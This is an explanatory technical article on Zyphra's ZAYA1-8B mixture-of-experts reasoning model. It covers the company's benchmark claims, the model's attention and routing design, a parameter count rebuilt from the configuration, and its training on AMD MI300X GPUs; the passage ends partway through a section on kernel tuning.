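# ZAYA1-8B, Zyphra's small reasoning model trained on AMD hardware

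## What Zyphra released and the ideas needed to follow it

ZAYA1-8B is a language model that Zyphra, an AI company in San Francisco, released on May 6, 2026. Zyphra built it mainly for mathematics and programming problems, which the model solves by writing out its reasoning at length before it answers. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produces) and run it on their own machines. Zyphra put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and offered the model free through its own cloud service the same day.

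According to the model card, Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B*, the model has 8.4 billion parameters and uses 760 million of them for any one token. Elsewhere Zyphra usually rounds these figures to 8 billion and 0.7 billion. The second figure should round to 0.8 billion, but the difference is too small to matter in comparisons with models several times the size.

### What Zyphra claimed

Zyphra made claims of varying strength about ZAYA1-8B in a press release, a post on its website and a technical report. In the press release, Zyphra (2026) claimed that the model matches or beats two much larger open-weight models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters) and Mistral's Mistral-Small-4-119B (119 billion). It also called the model competitive with DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, two reasoning models from 2025. Zyphra claimed that ZAYA1-8B approaches or exceeds Claude 4.5 Sonnet,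 Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 in mathematics when it uses Markovian RSA, a method introduced alongside the model that combines many attempts at the same problem.

In the website post *ZAYA1-8B*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues wrote that with Markovian RSA the model exceeds both Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-High (OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting) on the HMMT 2025 mathematics contest, by 89.6 to 88.3. Further down, they placed the model a few points behind GPT-5-High. Both statements can be true, because the order of the two models changes from one contest to another. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) wrote more cautiously that Markovian RSA narrows the gap to GPT-5-High and other much larger models. The claim most likely to be repeated, that a model with under a billion active parameters beat GPT-5, is the strongest of the versions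 Zyphra published.

Zyphra's broader claim is about efficiency, which it calls "intelligence density", meaning how well a model performs for the number of parameters it uses. This has no standard unit, so in practice the claim rests on comparing benchmark scores with parameter counts, and it depends on which parameter count is used.

The industry mostly trains on Nvidia chips, but Washbourne and colleagues described ZAYA1-8B as the first model of its type to go through pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning on AMD's MI300 chips. They did not include reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, in that claim.

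### Zyphra and its base model

Krithik Puthalath founded Zyphra and runs it. Beren Millidge, its co-founder and chief scientist, is one of the technical report's two corresponding authors. By October 2025, according to IBM (2025), Zyphra had raised its first large funding round at a valuation of $1 billion, and IBM had agreed to supply it with a large cluster of AMD chips over several years. Zyphra's stated purpose then was to train models for Maia, an AI agent for office workers. It has since also become a cloud business, opening a service for running open-weight models two days before it released ZAYA1-8B (Zyphra, 2026). Later that month, Forbes' *Artificial Intelligence Lab Zyphra Raising $500 Million To Challenge Nvidia Dominance* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Zyphra was seeking a valuation of at least $5 billion and that AMD had committed money to the round. If so, AMD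 has an interest in Zyphra's reputation beyond selling it chips, which matters when AMD vouches for the results.

ZAYA1-8B builds on ZAYA1-base, a model of nearly the same size that Zyphra published on November 24, 2025. ZAYA1-base had been trained to predict text but had not yet received the further training that teaches a model to solve problems. AMD (2025) said at the time that ZAYA1-base matched or exceeded several open models with more active parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-12B.

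### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. ZAYA1-8B's vocabulary has 262,272 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of the random choice, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a reliable score needs more than one attempt per problem.

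The parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts billions of them at once in small steps. ZAYA1-8B's parameters are arranged in 40 layers. The model represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, and each layer computes a change to that list and passes the updated list to the next layer.

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. If a calculation fixed the value of *x* forty lines ago, attention lets that value affect the line the model is writing now. Long texts take a lot of computation because attention, in its ordinary form, compares each new token with every earlier one. The rest of the layer processes each token separately and contains most of the model's parameters.

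A conventional ("dense") model uses all of its parameters to process every token. ZAYA1-8B is a mixture of experts, or MoE. Each layer holds 16 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small network called the router picks one of them for each token. The model therefore has two sizes. Its 0.76 billion active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes. The memory it needs depends on its total of 8.4 billion parameters, because every expert must be available in case the router picks it.

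Whether ZAYA1-8B counts as "small" depends on whether size is measured by computation or by memory. Washbourne and colleagues treat Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a dense model with 4 billion parameters, as one of its peers. ZAYA1-8B needs roughly a fifth as much computation per token as that model, but its weights take up about twice as much memory if both models store them at the same precision, which makes it harder to fit on a laptop.

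### Reasoning traces and the order of training

A model that answers immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation first, one pass through its layers. If it writes out its working before answering, in what is called a reasoning trace, it makes another pass for every token, and attention can use the intermediate results. In the first stage of ZAYA1-8B's reinforcement learning, the median response was about 17,600 tokens long, which would be about 13,000 words of ordinary English. Having few active parameters reduces the computation per token, but generating this many tokens offsets some of that reduction.

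Zyphra trained the model in four steps, each starting from the parameters that the one before had left.

- **Pretraining** is by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next token across 12 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text, and in doing so picks up language and a good deal of knowledge.
- **Midtraining** keeps the same exercise but changes the reading matter, here to 1.2 trillion tokens of longer texts that consist mostly of reasoning traces.
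- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** has the model imitate example answers to questions and instructions, which also teaches it the format of a conversation. Zyphra spent 660 billion tokens on this.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL)** drops the example answers. The model produces its own, each complete attempt being a rollout, and training makes the better ones more likely. For mathematics and code the judge is usually a verifier, a program that checks whether the final answer is right or the code works.

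With SFT, a reasoning model can only learn to copy existing traces, usually written by a stronger model. RL reinforces whatever leads to correct answers, including approaches absent from those examples. The model must sometimes succeed by itself, though, because it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

Zyphra divided the RL into four stages. The first three dealt mostly with puzzles, mathematics and code. The last, which Zyphra calls behavioral RL, trained conversation, style and instruction following, and its rewards came largely from a model that grades the responses. Zyphra measured the Markovian RSA scores on the pre-behavioral checkpoint, a copy of the model saved just before the last stage. The downloadable model went through all four stages.

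A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but the amount of computation spent on a question can still vary. Test-time compute is extra computation used when the model answers. One form is letting the model write a longer trace. Another is sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Markovian RSA is more elaborate. The model makes several attempts in parallel, and the software keeps only the ending of each. The model then receives a few of those endings at a time and tries to write a better solution from them, over several rounds.

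### What the tests measure

Zyphra's main claims rest on four benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers or automatic checks.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is a harder high-school contest. Its answers are also short, either a number or a formula, so a program can compare them with the official ones. LiveCodeBench tests a model on programming-contest problems by running the model's code against test cases. Its problems are dated, so testers can choose ones published after a model's training data ends. GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard for people outside the field, even with a web search.

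The two mathematics contests are graded only on the final answer, so a model can get full marks by flawed reasoning or by spotting a pattern it could not prove. This makes the contests easy to grade, but it also makes their problems similar to the ones with a verifier on which Zyphra trained the model, so they test what it has practised most. A high AIME score is good evidence of skill at contest problems, but much weaker evidence of skill at writing proofs, and weaker still of reasoning ability outside mathematics.

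The year after a contest's name identifies the exam used to test the model. The year matters because contest problems and solutions spread across the web within days, and a model trained on them may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. A recent exam leaves less opportunity for this than an old one.

### Averages over many attempts

For the mathematics tests, Washbourne and colleagues report avg@64, the proportion of attempts that are correct when the model tries each problem 64 times. If a test had two problems, and the model solved the first on all 64 attempts and the second on 16, its avg@64 would be 80 out of 128, or 62.5%. Its best-of-64 score, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, would be 100%.

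Avg@64 estimates how often a user who asks once will get the right answer. The 64 attempts at each problem are independent, and all of them count toward the average. Using many attempts reduces the effect of random token choices on the score. The team used avg@16, the same measure with 16 attempts per problem, for LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond.

Repeating the tests doesn't make up for how few questions they have. Each year's AIME consists of two papers of 15 questions, so one problem that a model always solves and another model never does accounts for a 3.3-point difference, however many attempts each gets. A lead of a point or two on such a test is weak evidence that one model is better at math.

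ZAYA1-8B has two easily confused sets of scores. One set comes from single attempts, averaged as above. The other comes from Markovian RSA, in which each final answer draws on many earlier attempts at the same problem. The headline 89.6 on HMMT 2025 is a Markovian RSA score. It is the average over the last round's answers, not the score of the best one, but the model used far more computation on each problem than it would in a single attempt.

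Combining attempts with Markovian RSA raised the pre-behavioral checkpoint's score on HMMT 2025 by 6.9 points, from 82.7 for single attempts to 89.6. Zyphra's main table gives a single-attempt score of 71.6, but that is for the finished model on HMMT 2026, so the 18-point difference between 71.6 and 89.6 does not measure the gain from Markovian RSA.

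## How the model computes a token

ZAYA1-8B first looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which holds a row of 2,048 numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. Each of the 40 layers then changes that row, first with attention and then with the chosen expert. Researchers call the row the residual stream because each step adds its output to the row instead of replacing it.

The published configuration file lists the attention step and the expert step separately, as Raschka notes in *Compressed Convolutional Attention*, an independent explanation of the design. The file therefore has 80 alternating entries, which can make the model look twice as deep as Zyphra describes it.

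ZAYA1-8B's layers differ from the usual MoE design in their attention, their router, and the way each step adds its output to the residual stream.

### Attention on shortened vectors

In ordinary attention, the model computes three vectors for each token. The query encodes what to look for in the earlier text, the key is what other tokens' queries are compared with, and the value holds the content to pass on. To compare a query with a key, the model multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, and a high total means a close match. A function called softmax turns the totals into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The model does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries.

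ZAYA1-8B uses Compressed Convolutional Attention (CCA), which works with shorter vectors than standard attention. Zyphra researchers introduced CCA in *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (Figliolia, Alonso and colleagues, October 2025) and tested it on small models. A standard layer in ZAYA1-8B would have 16 heads, each 128 numbers wide, so its queries, keys and values would each fill 2,048 numbers. With CCA, learned matrices produce queries of 1,024 numbers (8 heads) and keys and values of 256 numbers each (2 heads). The model compares queries with keys and averages the values at these smaller sizes, then a final matrix expands the result back to 2,048 numbers.

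Shortening the vectors loses information, and Figliolia and colleagues found that doing only this made the model clearly worse. To compensate, they added several operations that require little compute.

The first is a pair of convolutions, which here means weighted sums over neighbouring tokens. Write *u*ₜ for the 1,280 query and key numbers of the token at position *t*. The model computes

*c*ₜ = *a* · *u*ₜ + *b* · *u*ₜ₋₁

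*d*ₜ = *A* *c*ₜ + *B* *c*ₜ₋₁

In the first line, *a* and *b* each hold one learned weight for each of the 1,280 numbers, so every number mixes only with its counterpart from the previous token. In the second line, *A* and *B* are learned matrices that also mix the 128 numbers within each head. Each convolution combines a token with the one before it, so after both, each query and key draws on three tokens. If the text contains "x = 7" and each symbol is a token, the key for "7" can reflect the preceding "x =" before attention begins.

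The model then averages the query and key from before the convolutions and adds the average to both convolved vectors, a step Figliolia and colleagues call the q-k-mean. Each key head serves four query heads, so the key receives the mean over those four. This gives the original vectors a path around the convolutions. It also makes a token's query and key more alike, which raises the token's attention weight on itself.

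The model does not convolve the values. Raschka explains that queries and keys determine where attention goes, while values are only the content being averaged, and Figliolia and colleagues found that convolving the values worked poorly. Instead, the model delays half of the value heads by one token. ZAYA1-8B has two value heads, so one carries content from the current token and the other carries content from the previous token. In the second head, a query that matches the key for "7" retrieves the content of "=". Figliolia and colleagues describe this as a strong built-in bias, since half the heads have no access to the current token's content.

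The model rescales every query and key to a fixed length of √128, about 11.3, and multiplies the keys in each key head by that head's learned temperature, *T*. A higher temperature spreads the match scores further apart, so attention concentrates on fewer tokens. The model then encodes position with RoPE, a standard technique that rotates pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position. It rotates only half the numbers in each head, so the other half can match on content regardless of distance.

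Washbourne and colleagues changed only the temperature from the published form of CCA. The original multiplied the keys by exp(*T*), which can grow very fast during training, while ZAYA1-8B multiplies them by *T*. Because the vectors have fixed length, the highest possible match score is now *T* × √128, or about 57 at *T* = 5. The exponential version would allow about 1,680 at the same *T*. Scores that large push nearly all the weight onto one token and can destabilize training.

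### How CCA differs from the usual alternatives

As the model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache takes up more memory with each token, and the two most common ways of shrinking it still require most of the original computation.

In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one key head and one value head. This shrinks the cache because there are fewer keys and values to store, but every query head still compares its full-width query with every earlier token. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) also saves memory. It stores one short vector per token and expands it into full-size keys and values for the attention step. During training and prefill (when the model reads its prompt), MLA takes about as much computation as ordinary attention, plus some for the expansion.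 It also needs a small separate cache for position, because RoPE does not work directly on its compressed vectors.

CCA never expands the keys and values, so it saves computation as well as memory. ZAYA1-8B combines CCA with GQA's sharing, a method Zyphra calls CCGQA. This shrinks the queries by a factor of 2 and the cache by a factor of 8. Each layer has 8 query heads instead of the 16 in a standard layer, so comparing tokens takes half as many multiplications.

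The total computation for the comparisons still grows with the square of the text's length. Halving the computation per comparison therefore lets the model handle a text only about 1.4 times as long with the same total.

### What the attention experiments found

Figliolia and colleagues compared the methods in dense models matched at 1 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Every method except standard attention used a cache a quarter of the standard size. The loss in the table measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

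| Attention method | Loss | Average of five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.297 | 58.2 |
| GQA | 2.297 | 57.2 |
| MLA | 2.321 | 57.7 |
| CCA | 2.307 | 57.0 |
| CCGQA | 2.286 | 58.6 |

(The published table gives MLA an average of 58.2, but its five scores average 57.7.)

CCGQA had the lowest loss and the highest benchmark average of the five. Plain CCA had a lower loss than MLA but a higher one than standard attention and GQA, and its benchmark average was the lowest. The CCGQA model had 16 query heads and used about as much computation as GQA, so this result supports the method's quality more than its savings. The margins are also small. CCGQA beat standard attention by 0.011 in loss, and Figliolia and colleagues report a difference nearly that large for a single CCA model, which they list with identical benchmark scores but a loss of 2.307 in one table and 2.315 in another.

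A second comparison, closer to ZAYA1-8B, used small MoE models with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. One of them had the same 8 query heads and 2 key-value heads as ZAYA1-8B. In the abstract, Figliolia and colleagues wrote that this layout outperformed every other method while using half the cache of GQA and MLA, but in the body they wrote that it could match MLA. They describe a single experiment, so the weaker claim seems safer, though matching MLA with half the cache would still be a good result.

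They also ran ablations, adding one component at a time to measure its contribution. In the small MoE, shortening the vectors alone gave a loss of 2.280. Adding one convolution lowered it to 2.264, a second convolution to 2.252, the value delay to 2.248, and the query-key mean to 2.241. The total drop of 0.039 means that the model gave the correct next token about 4% more probability on average. Most of the drop came from the convolutions. In the dense model, the same additions lowered the loss by only 0.015, and the benchmark average rose and fell as components were added.

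Figliolia and colleagues timed the attention step on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. With ZAYA1-8B's compression settings and 16,000 tokens of text, prefill ran 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as with standard attention and 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as with GQA. These speedups required a custom program that fuses the operations, because a simple implementation loses much of the gain to overhead.

Figliolia and colleagues cautioned that the advantage of their method, CCA, over GQA and MLA might shrink as models grow, because CCA builds in more assumptions about how text works, and such assumptions tend to help small models most. Washbourne and colleagues take ZAYA1-8B's performance as evidence that CCA still works at 8 billion parameters and on long reasoning traces. It clearly does, but testing whether it still beats the alternatives would require a second model of the same size, trained on the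 same data with GQA or MLA.

### The size of the KV cache

The memory for each token follows from the configuration. Every layer stores a key and a value for each of 2 heads, with 128 numbers in each and 2 bytes per number:

40 layers × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 40,960 bytes

The key-value cache takes about 41 KB per token, or 5.4 GB at the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens. Standard attention with 16 key-value heads would need eight times as much, 328 KB per token and 43 GB at full length. For a response of 17,600 tokens, the median early in reinforcement learning, the model's cache takes 0.7 GB, compared with 5.8 GB for standard attention.

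GQA, an older and simpler method, would have a cache of exactly the same size with 2 key-value heads. The case for CCA is therefore that it maintains quality at this level of compression and does less computation.

CCA's convolutions and value delay depend on the tokens just before the current one, so the software has to keep those inputs in memory between steps, in addition to the KV cache. *ZAYA1 8B JANGTQ4*, the description of a compressed copy of the model, lists 2,560 numbers per layer for the convolutions and 2,048 for the delay. At 2 bytes each, that is about 369 KB across the 40 layers, the same as nine tokens of KV cache, and it does not grow with the length of the text. The added difficulty is mostly in programming, because software written for ordinary attention has no place to store this state.

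### Choosing one expert out of 16

After attention, the token goes to the router. In most MoE models, the router is a single matrix that turns the residual stream into one score per expert. In ZAYA1-8B, that matrix would have 2,048 × 16, or about 33,000, weights per layer. The model's actual router has about 660,000, twenty times as many.

It works in stages. A matrix first reduces the 2,048 numbers to a routing vector of 256. The router then adds a fraction of the routing vector from the layer before:

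*r*ₗ = *W* *x*ₗ + γ *r*ₗ₋₁

Here *x*ₗ is the residual stream at layer *l*, *W* is the reducing matrix and γ is a learned number. The previous layer's routing vector includes a share of the one before it, so the influence of earlier layers fades with distance. If γ were 0.5 at every layer, a layer's routing vector would include half of the previous layer's contribution, a quarter of the one before that, and so on. Zyphra calls this Exponential Depth Averaging. It gives each router some information about how earlier layers routed the token, which a standard router does not have.

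The routing vector then passes through a small three-layer neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which can represent more complicated rules than a single matrix. Softmax turns the MLP's 16 outputs into probabilities. These are adjusted slightly to balance the load across experts, and the token goes to the expert with the highest adjusted value.

The chosen expert expands the token's 2,048 numbers to 4,096 and splits these into two halves. It passes one half through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other half. A final matrix turns the resulting 2,048 numbers into an update for the residual stream.

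Washbourne and colleagues report that, in ablations with a fixed total parameter count, putting extra parameters into the router improved the model more than putting them into the experts or the attention. This makes sense, since a router with well under a million parameters determines how a layer uses about 200 million. But they do not give the size of the improvement alongside the claim, so it is harder to judge than the attention results.

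Several software versions of the model contain a route missing from the technical report's configuration table. The miniature ZAYA1 published by tiny-random, a Hugging Face account that makes small models for debugging, has a router with 17 outputs for 16 experts. OsaurusAI's *ZAYA1-8B-JANGTQ_K*, a compressed copy of the model, describes the extra output as a skip route, which lets a token pass through the layer without using any expert. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025), the report on the base model, allows for the same option in its list of matrix sizes. A token that takes the skip route uses 12.6 million fewer parameters in that layer, so the model's active parameter count is a maximum and the average could be lower.

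### Keeping the experts evenly used

Without some correction, routers tend to favour a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve faster, and attract still more tokens, while the rest of the model goes to waste. ZAYA1-8B counters this with a bias for each expert, a number that the router adds to the expert's probability when it picks the winner. After every batch, the training software measures the error for each expert:

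error = share of tokens the expert received − 1/16

Pretraining used batches of 16 million tokens, so each of the 16 experts would get 1 million tokens, or 6.25%, if the load were even. Suppose one expert received 1.6 million tokens, or 10%. Its error would be +0.0375, and the software would lower its bias. If another expert received 320,000 tokens, or 2%, its error would be −0.0425, and the software would raise its bias.

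The biases mainly affect tokens that have similar probabilities for two experts. If a token has a probability of 0.48 for the overused expert and 0.45 for the underused one, biases of −0.02 and +0.02 change these to 0.46 and 0.47, and the token switches to the underused expert. A token with a probability of 0.90 for the overused expert stays where it is. Because the choice of expert is all-or-nothing, a tiny numerical difference can also switch a token when the probabilities are close, which causes problems in reinforcement learning.

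The general idea comes from DeepSeek. Zyphra changed it by feeding the error into AdamW, a standard training algorithm that sets the size of each adjustment from running averages of past errors. Washbourne and colleagues compare Zyphra's version to the controllers that keep industrial machinery at a set point. They found that it settled faster and more steadily than DeepSeek's.

Washbourne and colleagues measured balance by the entropy of the load, scaled so that 1 means all experts get equal shares. A router that used only 8 of the 16 experts, evenly, would score 0.75. In a test model of 1.8 billion parameters, the new router reached an even load sooner than a linear router did. They also saw fewer balancing failures in their training runs, and quicker recovery when the mix of training data changed.

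The two Zyphra reports differ on how the router balances load. Anthony and colleagues wrote that it does so within each microbatch, the few sequences that a chip processes at one time, while Washbourne and colleagues wrote that it does so over the whole batch. The choice affects how much the experts can specialize. If a microbatch contained only code, balancing within it would force the code to spread over all 16 experts, but balancing over the whole batch would let a few experts handle most of it.

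### Why one expert and no shared expert

ZAYA1-8B sends each token to only one expert, whereas many recent MoE models send each token to several and add up their outputs. It also has no shared expert (Zyphra calls it a residual expert), which many recent models use to process every token so that the other experts don't all have to learn the same common patterns.

Washbourne and colleagues chose one expert per token because it did better than several in experiments that used their own router and held computation fixed. They hypothesize that the larger router assigns a higher probability to its top choice and that the experts are more specialized, so a second expert has less to add. A second expert would also contribute little to the sum, because the model multiplies each expert's output by its probability. They observed that the new router concentrates its probability on fewer experts than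 linear routers do. This supports the hypothesis but does not establish that the experts are more specialized, because a router can assign a high probability to the wrong expert. They give the same explanation for leaving out the shared expert, which they found unnecessary in their experiments.

Washbourne and colleagues also describe 16 experts per layer as relatively fine-grained and say this improved performance at a fixed parameter count. Sixteen is few by current standards. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 per layer, and OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model close to ZAYA1-8B in total size, has 64.

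A model that uses one of 16 experts for each token would waste most of its expert weights if the experts were nearly identical. Washbourne and colleagues checked for this by comparing the experts' weights. For each expert, they found the 128 directions, out of a possible 2,048, along which its input matrix acts most strongly. They then measured how much these directions overlap for every pair of experts in a layer, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the two sets span the same space). Two random sets would overlap by 128/2,048, or 0.0625.

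The overlap between ZAYA1-8B's experts averaged 0.0904 on the input side, or 1.45 times the random level, and 0.0990 on the output matrices, or 1.58 times. The input and output ratios were 1.48 and 1.36 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1.65 and 1.40 for OLMoE-1B-7B, and 2.12 and 1.88 for LFM2-8B-A1B, which is about the same size as ZAYA1-8B. Relative to the random level, ZAYA1-8B had the lowest input overlap of the four models and the second-highest output overlap. Its input overlap rose with depth, from 0.075 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.105 in the last.

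These numbers rule out that the experts have collapsed into copies of each other, which is all Washbourne and colleagues claim. They are weaker evidence about finer differences between experts. The 128 directions account for only 18% of the total strength of ZAYA1-8B's input matrices, against 25% to 31% in the other models, so the comparison leaves out most of what its experts do. Two experts could also act on the same directions but do different things with them. If ZAYA1-8B's experts were more specialized than those of other models, as the hypothesis about the router suggests, the model might be expected to stand out on both measures, but it stands out on neither.

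### Adding the result to the residual stream

In a standard model, each step adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the rest alone. Everything that earlier layers wrote stays there at full strength, and the numbers tend to grow with depth. ZAYA1-8B scales both parts before it adds them:

new *x* = (α₁ · *x* + β₁) + (α₂ · output + β₂)

Each α and β is a learned list of 2,048 numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and each layer has its own. Training starts with every α at 1 and every β at 0, so the formula is initially ordinary addition.

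Suppose one number in the stream is 5.0 and the layer's output for it is 0.4. Ordinary addition gives 5.4. If training has moved α₁ to 0.9 and α₂ to 1.2, with both βs still at 0, the result is 4.5 + 0.48, or 4.98. If α₁ were 0.9 at ten steps in a row, the starting value's contribution would shrink to about 35% of its original size. The model can thus learn to discard information that is no longer useful.

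Washbourne and colleagues count four lists per layer, which add 4 × 40 × 2,048 = 327,680 parameters, or 0.04% of the active total. The 80 entries in the configuration file might suggest that the attention and expert steps each have four lists of their own, which would double the number but keep it below 0.1%. The base model's report describes a slightly different version, which scaled the input to each step instead of the output and, by the report's count, had half as many lists.

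Washbourne and colleagues found that residual scaling helped about as much as a gating method proposed by Alibaba's Qwen team, without the extra matrix that method needs. Residual scaling also controlled the size of the residual stream across layers. As with the router, they report no scores for these findings.

That kind of control is more useful in a deep model, and ZAYA1-8B is deep for its size, with 40 MoE layers against 22 in LFM2-8B-A1B and 16 in OLMoE-1B-7B. More layers let a model perform more successive computations on each token, which could plausibly help with reasoning. But none of the experiments described here varied the number of layers, so the benefit of depth is a hypothesis, with much less evidence than there is for the benefit of the convolutions.

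### Counting the parameters

When the token leaves the last layer, the model compares the token's 2,048 numbers with every row of the embedding to score each possible next token. Many models use a separate matrix for this step, but ZAYA1-8B uses the same embedding for input and output, according to the configuration in Hugging Face's *ZAYA* (2026), the documentation for its model-running library. This sharing affects the model's advertised size.

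The configuration is detailed enough to rebuild the parameter count from the sizes of the matrices. One layer's attention has 2,048 × 1,024 weights for the queries, 2,048 × 256 each for the keys and the values, and 1,024 × 2,048 for the output, or 5.2 million in all. An expert has 2,048 × 4,096 plus 2,048 × 2,048, or 12.6 million. Over 40 layers, in millions of parameters:

| Part | Used for one token | Stored |
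|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 210 | 210 |
| Convolutions | 13 | 13 |
| Routers | 26 | 26 |
| Experts (1 of 16 used) | 503 | 8,053 |
| Residual scaling and normalization | under 1 | under 1 |
| **All layers** | **753** | **8,303** |
| Embedding (262,272 × 2,048) | 537 | 537 |
| **With the embedding** | **1,290** | **8,840** |

The advertised 760 million active parameters match the count for the layers alone to within 1%. Including the embedding would raise the count to 1.29 billion, so Zyphra's figure must exclude it.

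ZAYA1-8B has 8.84 billion parameters in total, including the embedding. The weights that Washbourne and colleagues released take up 17.68 GB, which gives exactly that total at 2 bytes per parameter. jimburtoft (2026) gives the same total in *Add ZAYA1-base contrib model (MoE with CCA attention)*, a proposal to run the base model on Amazon's chips. Anthony and colleagues gave 8.3 billion for the base model, which is the sum without the embedding. The 8.4 billion on ZAYA1-8B's model card matches neither figure.

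Leaving the embedding out of the active count is reasonable for input, where the model only looks up one row per token. It is harder to defend for output, because the model multiplies its 2,048 numbers by the entire embedding to generate each token. Those 537 million parameters make up about two-fifths of all the weights used to generate one token. This multiplication adds very little computation to prefill, where the model needs next-token scores only at the end of the prompt, but a reasoning model spends most of its time generating tokens.

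ZAYA1-8B has under a billion active parameters only if the count excludes the output step. Including that step also changes comparisons with other models. If the 4 billion parameters of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 include its embedding, as a total normally would, the matching figure for ZAYA1-8B is 1.29 billion. ZAYA1-8B then needs about a third as much computation per token as the Qwen model, rather than a fifth.

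## What was trained on AMD hardware

Zyphra ran every stage of ZAYA1-8B's training before RL on AMD's MI300X, a GPU (graphics processing unit) that competes with Nvidia's. GPUs do thousands of multiplications at once, which suits the matrix arithmetic in a language model. Most training software is written for Nvidia's chips and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that switches to AMD's counterpart, ROCm, has to convert its programs, find out which ones run slowly, and rewrite those.

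### The cluster

The cluster had 1,024 GPUs, with eight in each of its 128 servers, or nodes, according to Zyphra's *ZAYA1*, a November 2025 post about the base model. IBM built the cluster with Zyphra and AMD and runs it in its cloud. Zyphra got access to the first part in early September 2025, and IBM planned to expand the cluster in 2026.

During pretraining, every GPU held a copy of the model and processed different texts. After each step, the GPUs combined their gradients, the corrections each had computed for the parameters. They had to exchange billions of numbers every few seconds, and a single slow connection could delay all of the GPUs.

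Each GPU has its own AMD Pollara network card, which carries 400 gigabits per second, so a node can send 3.2 terabits per second. The network has a rails-only layout, in which each GPU's card connects to switches that serve the GPUs in the same position in other nodes. Anthony and colleagues chose this layout because it needs fewer switches and simpler wiring than a general-purpose network. Traffic between GPUs in different positions is slower, but the software mostly avoids it by combining gradients inside each node first. A second network carries training data and saved copies of the model.

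Inside a node, a link of 64 gigabytes per second joins each pair of GPUs. The bandwidth available to one GPU therefore depends on how many others take part:

bandwidth per GPU = (*n* − 1) × 64 GB/s

On an AMD server, two GPUs working together get 64 GB/s each, while eight get 448 GB/s each. Nvidia's comparable servers connect the GPUs through a switch, which gives each one full bandwidth no matter how many are working together. Anthony and colleagues concluded that on AMD a job should be split across all eight GPUs in a node or not split at all.

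Published figures for the size of the cluster disagree. In Zyphra's website post, Washbourne and colleagues gave it as 1,024 MI300X nodes, which would mean 8,192 GPUs. Zyphra's press release gives 1,024 GPUs, which matches the 128 nodes of eight GPUs each, so "nodes" is almost certainly a slip. An undated AMD case study says Zyphra pretrained ZAYA1-8B on 1,536 GPUs in 192 nodes. The larger number may include the expansion IBM had planned for 2026, but Zyphra had finished pretraining by November 2025, so the expansion could have been used only for later stages of training.

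### What 192 GB of memory saved

Each MI300X has 192 GB of memory. ZAYA1-8B's weights take up 17.7 GB of it, and the gradients take up the same amount or twice as much, depending on their precision. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, stores a more precise copy of every parameter along with one or two running averages. This takes up about 73 GB by Anthony and colleagues' formula.

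Zyphra divided only the optimizer's data among the GPUs, a method called ZeRO-1. This split the 73 GB of optimizer data across 1,024 GPUs, leaving about 71 MB on each. Each GPU could then hold the whole model and its gradients in 35 to 53 GB and use the rest of its memory for activations, the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. Each GPU could fit five texts of 4,096 tokens at a time. A training step used 4,096 such texts, or four per GPU, so each GPU could process its share in one pass.

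Zyphra didn't need to split the model itself among GPUs, though it might have had to with less memory. Tensor parallelism would have divided each matrix among several GPUs. Expert parallelism would have put different experts on different GPUs, so that tokens had to travel to the right GPU and back in every layer. Both methods add communication and complicate the software.

The large memory was more a convenience than a necessity for a model this size. An Nvidia H100 with 80 GB could also hold 35 to 53 GB of weights and gradients, though with much less room for activations. The extra memory matters more with long texts. Beren Millidge, Zyphra's chief scientist, told AMD that Zyphra could train on texts of up to 16,000 tokens without splitting them across GPUs.

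### What Zyphra wrote or tuned for AMD

Zyphra describes converting the software as the easy part. An automatic tool translated its kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, from CUDA to AMD's equivalent language. Anthony and colleagues found that a basic version of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open training framework, mostly worked without changes. Millidge says the team spent most of its time making the converted kernels fast.

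Much of this tuning concerned matrix multiplication. Anthony and colleagues timed many matrix sizes with each of AMD's software libraries and stored the fastest choice for each size in a table. They found that an MI300X reaches full speed only when a multiplication involves about 200 billion operations. ZAYA1's experts work on much smaller pieces. If the router spreads a text of 4,096 tokens evenly, each of the 16 experts gets 256 tokens, and multiplying them by the expert's first matrix takes

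2 × 256 × 2,048 × 4,096 ≈ 4.3 billion operations.

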